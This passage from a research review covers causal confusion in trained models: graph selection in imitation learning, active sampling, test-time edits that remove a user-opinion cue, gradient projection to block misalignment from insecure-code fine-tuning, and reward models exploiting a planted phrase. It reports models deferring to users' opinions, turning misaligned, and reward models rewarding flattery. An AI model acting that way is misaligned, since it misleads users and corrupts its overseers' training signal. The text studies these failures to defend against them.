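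That success only partly carried over to computer code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models judge whether programs were correct, then tried to predict which verdicts were right. When the programming language changed, a classifier that read all the activations at one layer of Qwen3-Coder scored 0.668, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that read only the part the researchers had found to control the verdict scored 0.728. The second classifier had no reliable advantage for gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers trained the classifiers on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical programming tasks, both Qwen3-Coder classifiers scored below 0.5.

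Activations can control a model's verdict without predicting whether that verdict is correct. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying the selected activations produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but those activations were no better than randomly selected ones at predicting whether the model's own verdict was correct.

In these studies, "causal" refers to what influences the output inside the network. The driving network that brakes when the dashboard light is on presumably has activations that represent the light, and changing them would change its braking. Those activations would cause the network's decision, even though the light does not cause the driver to brake. This internal evidence can identify the feature a model relies on, but to call the reliance causal confusion, researchers also need to know how the feature relates to the outcome in the world.

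## Whether removing the confusion repairs the failure

If researchers break a model's reliance on a cue, the performance it recovers can show how much of its failure the cue caused. But they also need a control, because almost any further training can improve a model. For example, Xing and colleagues added recordings to stop a robot arm from confusing camera angles with tasks. The recordings broke the correlation, but they also gave the model extra training.

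A stricter experiment would train a second copy of the model on the same number of new recordings, but with the correlation left intact. If only the first copy recovered, confusion had caused the failure. If both recovered, the model had needed more training. If neither did, it may have lacked a skill or relied on some other cue.

### Choosing among possible causes

De Haan and colleagues proposed the first remedy in 2019, for networks misled by a marker of the previous action. If a network receives n inputs, each of them either influences the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs. A graph G is a list of n ones and zeros. Instead of training a separate network for each graph, they train one network for all of them:

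action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

For each training example, they draw a random graph G that assigns a one or a zero to each input in X. They multiply each input by its assigned number and train the network to predict the expert's action from the result. The network also receives G, so it can tell a hidden input from one whose value is zero. With two inputs, a pedestrian and a brake light, one network would learn four driving policies, based on both inputs, the pedestrian alone, the light alone, and neither input.

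The researchers cannot tell from the recordings which driver to trust, so the second step uses interventions. In each trial run, the network uses one graph for a whole episode, and the researchers record its total reward. A linear regression estimates how much each input contributes to the reward, and later runs favour graphs that include the useful inputs. This avoids trying every graph, which would be impractical because 30 inputs allow more than a billion graphs. Alternatively, the researchers collect the situations in which the candidate drivers disagree most, ask what the expert would do there, and favour the graphs whose drivers match the expert's answers.

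In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs brought the network close to the performance of one that had never seen the marker. The chosen graph kept the true causes and left out the marker. Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, but it took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the imitator reaches and the imitator trains on those labels. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn similar rewards.

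De Haan and colleagues ran a comparison that comes close to the control described above. They trained a network with the same random masks but left every input on when it acted. This network did better than an ordinary imitator but much worse than the network that used the chosen graph. Both networks had the same masked training, so most of the difference between them must have come from switching off the marker.

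The Atari games were harder because an image is not already divided into separate causes. The researchers first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance even without the marker. Apart from that loss, trial runs restored all the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown, and some of it in Enduro. Expert queries did not help, possibly because agreement with the expert is a poor predictor of reward. The method also did worse in MountainCar when the researchers scrambled the inputs so that each one mixed causes with the marker. After 20 expert queries, it scored −165 with scrambled inputs, compared with −140 without scrambling.

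Kirk and Krueger doubt that anyone could specify the candidate graphs in more general settings. A language model's input doesn't come with a list of possible causes, and switching inputs off cannot add a cause that is missing from the data.

### Getting more from the same data

One remedy needs neither trial runs nor an expert, provided that the data already contain some counterexamples. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023; not the group behind *Context is Environment*) trained agents on fixed records of play and changed only how often each record came up. They trained several networks to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in that situation, and sampled records more often where the networks disagreed most. Another version favoured records with large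 prediction errors.

In one test, an agent drives behind other vehicles towards a traffic light, and a tile in the corner of the picture turns yellow whenever the vehicle in front has stopped. Obeying the tile instead of the light gives the right action in 98% of the data. With ordinary sampling, the agent needed four times as many training steps as an agent that never saw the tile. Active sampling removed almost all of this delay.

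A maze test shows more clearly what active sampling repaired. The training data contained 6,000 episodes with the goal in the top-right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place. When the goal was in the usual corner, agents trained with active sampling and agents trained with ordinary sampling did equally well. When it was elsewhere, the agents with active sampling reached the others' best score in half the training steps. The agents with ordinary sampling could still solve hard mazes, so their failures came from confusion about where the goal was.

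Both kinds of agent ended with similar rewards in the maze, which fits the earlier theory of statistical skew, in which longer training slowly weakens a cue. In Enduro, with the previous action shown on the screen, active sampling raised the final reward by about 40%. Agents trained this way on 70% of the data also beat agents trained by ordinary sampling on all of it. That gain is harder to attribute to the displayed action, because extra practice on difficult moments might help even an agent with no cue to unlearn.

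The choice of game also matters. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues added the same marker to 20 Atari games and found this kind of confusion in only a few. They chose Enduro because the marker consistently did harm there. So a cue that accurately predicts an expert's next action often does no noticeable damage.

#### Features that a network has learned but does not use

In last-layer retraining, researchers freeze all of a classifier's layers except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. They then refit the last layer's weights on examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If accuracy recovers, the earlier layers must already have represented features more reliable than the cue, because retraining the last layer cannot create new features. The control would be to refit the same weights on an equal number of ordinary examples.

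A commenter on Kirk and Krueger's post cited *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (usually dated 2023) as evidence that networks learn such features without using them. Another commenter was less hopeful, pointing to Waterbirds, a bird image dataset used in that paper. This commenter argued that if ERM relies on the background even when the training data contain counterexamples, researchers should solve that problem before turning to new conditions. One of the post's authors expected more data and computing power to solve most problems of that kind, but not the problem of missing causes.

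When last-layer retraining fails, the network may never have learned the cause, or it may represent the cause in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. Newer papers still cite the method. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites it along with a 2025 method that uses diffusion models to help balance the data.

### Averaging over edited inputs

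A user who cannot retrain a model can still change what it reads. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, rewrite each input once for every value the cue could take, query the model on each version, and average the answers:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(x with the cue set to s)

Here M is the model's probability for the answer "yes", and the weights wₛ add up to 1. In one task, a model judges whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the cue is a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. The average no longer depends on the opinion the user gave, as long as the weights don't depend on it either.

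Matton and colleagues prove that the best predictor that ignores the cue has this form. The right weight for each value is its probability in the training data, given the rest of the text. Because the weights depend on the training data, the model's answers and a set of unlabelled test questions are generally not enough to find them.

A model's estimates under user approval and disapproval do not determine how to weight them in an average. Suppose the model gives a solution an 80% chance of being correct if the user approves of it and 20% if the user disapproves. If users in training approved of 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, the two estimates should get equal weight, which gives the solution a 50% chance of being correct. If users instead approved of 94% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones, the model would give the same two estimates, but the right weights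 would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the right probability would be 68%. The two cases imply different overall shares of correct solutions, but checking which share is right requires labels.

Equal weights would give 50% in both cases. Such estimates can be badly calibrated, but Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights still rank the examples correctly. They also propose estimating the weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works if the model has learned how common such texts were in training and the edits change only the cue. Their final method runs three checks for signs that these assumptions fail or that the cue is too weak to matter, and uses equal weights if any check finds such a sign.

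The researchers tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to grade mathematics and also tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with the person's gender as the cue. They fine-tuned some models on data with a strong link between cue and label, then reversed the link in the test data. The table shows the chance that a model ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

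| Task and fine-tuning | Original input | Average over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Mathematics, answers only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answers only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

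These repairs involve no extra training, so the gains cannot come from practice. In the fourth and fifth rows, averaging restores nearly all the performance that balanced training would have achieved, so the cue accounts for almost all of the failure.

The models in the third row, used as their developers released them, followed the user's opinion so closely that they did far worse than guessing when that opinion was usually wrong. Removing its influence brought them only slightly above guessing, because they were also poor at grading mathematics. In the last row, gender explains little of the models' error. The method helps only with cues that someone has already identified and can edit.

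### Blocking a correlation during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to stop a model from learning a correlation that nobody has identified beforehand. Their three-stage method, published in May 2026, relies on their proof that when fine-tuning examples share one persona but differ in content, the persona dominates the strongest direction in the weight change.

First, they fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, using a small set of added weights. For each layer's weight change ΔW, they then calculate the pair of unit vectors u and v that describes its strongest direction. Finally, they discard the fine-tuned weights and start again, this time removing that direction from every gradient g:

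g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

This method leaves the pretrained weights alone and mostly prevents fine-tuning from adding to them in the direction. Deleting the direction from the model's activations instead would also delete anything useful pretraining had stored there.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the projected version. The first two datasets are known to cause misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The third is Reddit advice on personal finance, 70% of it from right-leaning posts.

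| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary → projected | Task score, ordinary → projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% → 0.0% | 93.9% → 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% → 0.5% | 2.28 → 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 → 0.397 | 0.77 → 0.99 out of 5 |

An earlier experiment that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe supports their causal account. When researchers fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the model did not become misaligned. The persona implied by the data therefore mattered more than the code.

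Only the financial task provides much evidence about lost competence. Before fine-tuning, the model's advice scored 1.69 for substance, and the model gave a right-leaning answer with probability 0.336. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the substance score by 0.92 points. The projection removed 55% of the political drift but restored only 0.22 points of substance. If substance recovers in proportion to the drift removed, removing all the drift would still restore less than half of the loss. Something else in the Reddit posts, perhaps their casual style, probably caused the rest.

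Blocking one direction may also lead the model to use another. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried the same projection with a direction taken from labelled examples of misaligned answers, and 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass through the insecure code and 3.3% after two. With the direction found without labels, the rate stayed at zero through three passes.

### Whether further training is enough

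Kirk and Krueger considered the most important question to be whether fine-tuning could correct what a model had learned in pretraining. A commenter suggested that a confused model might fail at first in a decision setting, but lose its confusion by learning from those failures. One of the authors replied that continual fine-tuning with a similar ERM objective would instead help the model learn the new setting's spurious correlations. The author added that training online where people use the model would be better, but that it was still an open question whether this would be enough.

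In the ice-cream example, fine-tuning the first town's model on records from the cloudier town would correct its predictions there. The model would then pass every test on held-out records from that town, but it would still advise the seller to give away shorts.

In reinforcement learning, the model would have to try the giveaway. If it chose customers at random, sales per person would be the same with or without free shorts, and the reward would show that the shorts had no effect on sales. De Haan and colleagues, whose trial runs work for the same reason, note that their procedure can be described as a form of reinforcement learning. It needed few runs because the candidate policies produced by passive training already included a good one. This suggests that a modest amount of interaction could repair a large pretrained model, if pretraining has given it the right alternatives.

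Interaction lets a model test only what its actions can change. The CoinRun agent was trained by reinforcement learning and still learned the wrong goal, because it could not move the coin. Similarly, a language model that practises mathematics learns which steps lead to an answer that a checker accepts. This training doesn't let it change what people wear, so its beliefs about whether wearing shorts increases ice-cream sales may stay the same.

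#### Comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning

Most published comparisons favour reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce recorded answers. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning does better for legal translation, and summarises several earlier results. In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared the methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They concluded that models trained with supervised fine-tuning tend to memorise their training data, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalise better to new conditions. Another team found that reinforcement learning had an advantage of eight percentage points on unfamiliar medical questions.

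Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that supervised fine-tuning often looked worse because researchers stopped training too early or used poor data. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had got worse at some tasks, but after eight passes it had also improved at coding and science. The table compares several kinds of training data.

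| Training data | Mathematics (AIME24) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same problems with only short solutions | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

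The second and third rows use the same problems, so the written reasoning accounts for most of the difference. The arithmetic game taught the model nothing about science, but its solutions contained habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. This agrees with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a model can learn a general strategy from records of someone else using it. The benefit depended on the model, since weaker ones tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its habits. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

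These results refute the claim that passive fine-tuning can only memorise, but they do not show that it matches reinforcement learning. Another model wrote the reasoning, and a program kept only the solutions with correct answers, so the data already came from a form of trial and error. Better scores in a new subject also do not show which features a model relies on, which matters more for causal confusion. A direct test would plant the same cue in both kinds of training, match the amount of practice, and then reverse the cue.

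### Cues that the reward introduces

Reinforcement learning can add misleading cues of its own when the reward comes from another model. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that reward models can respond to length or flattering phrases instead of quality.

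They planted one such cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test, the phrase appeared equally often in both. A standard reward model picked the preferred response 11.4 percentage points less often than a similar model trained without the phrase. For their own design, the drop was 1.7 points.

That design splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to prevent this. Yang and colleagues call the first part causal, but the objective does not guarantee that, so the results are better evidence for the method than its name is. If people's choices correlate with length, the objective favors encoding length in the part that determines the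 reward. The preference data alone cannot show whether people chose a response because it was long.

The choice of reward model also affected competence. Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm but different reward models. With the standard reward model, average accuracy on unfamiliar sets of mathematics problems rose from 80.0% to 83.1%, but accuracy on GSM-Hard, a more difficult set, fell from 54.5% to 50.3%. With their own reward model, accuracy on GSM-Hard rose to 71.0%, so the standard reward model caused the decline, not reinforcement learning itself. But a rival reward model that does not try to separate causal features reached 70.1%, so most of the improvement does not depend on that separation.
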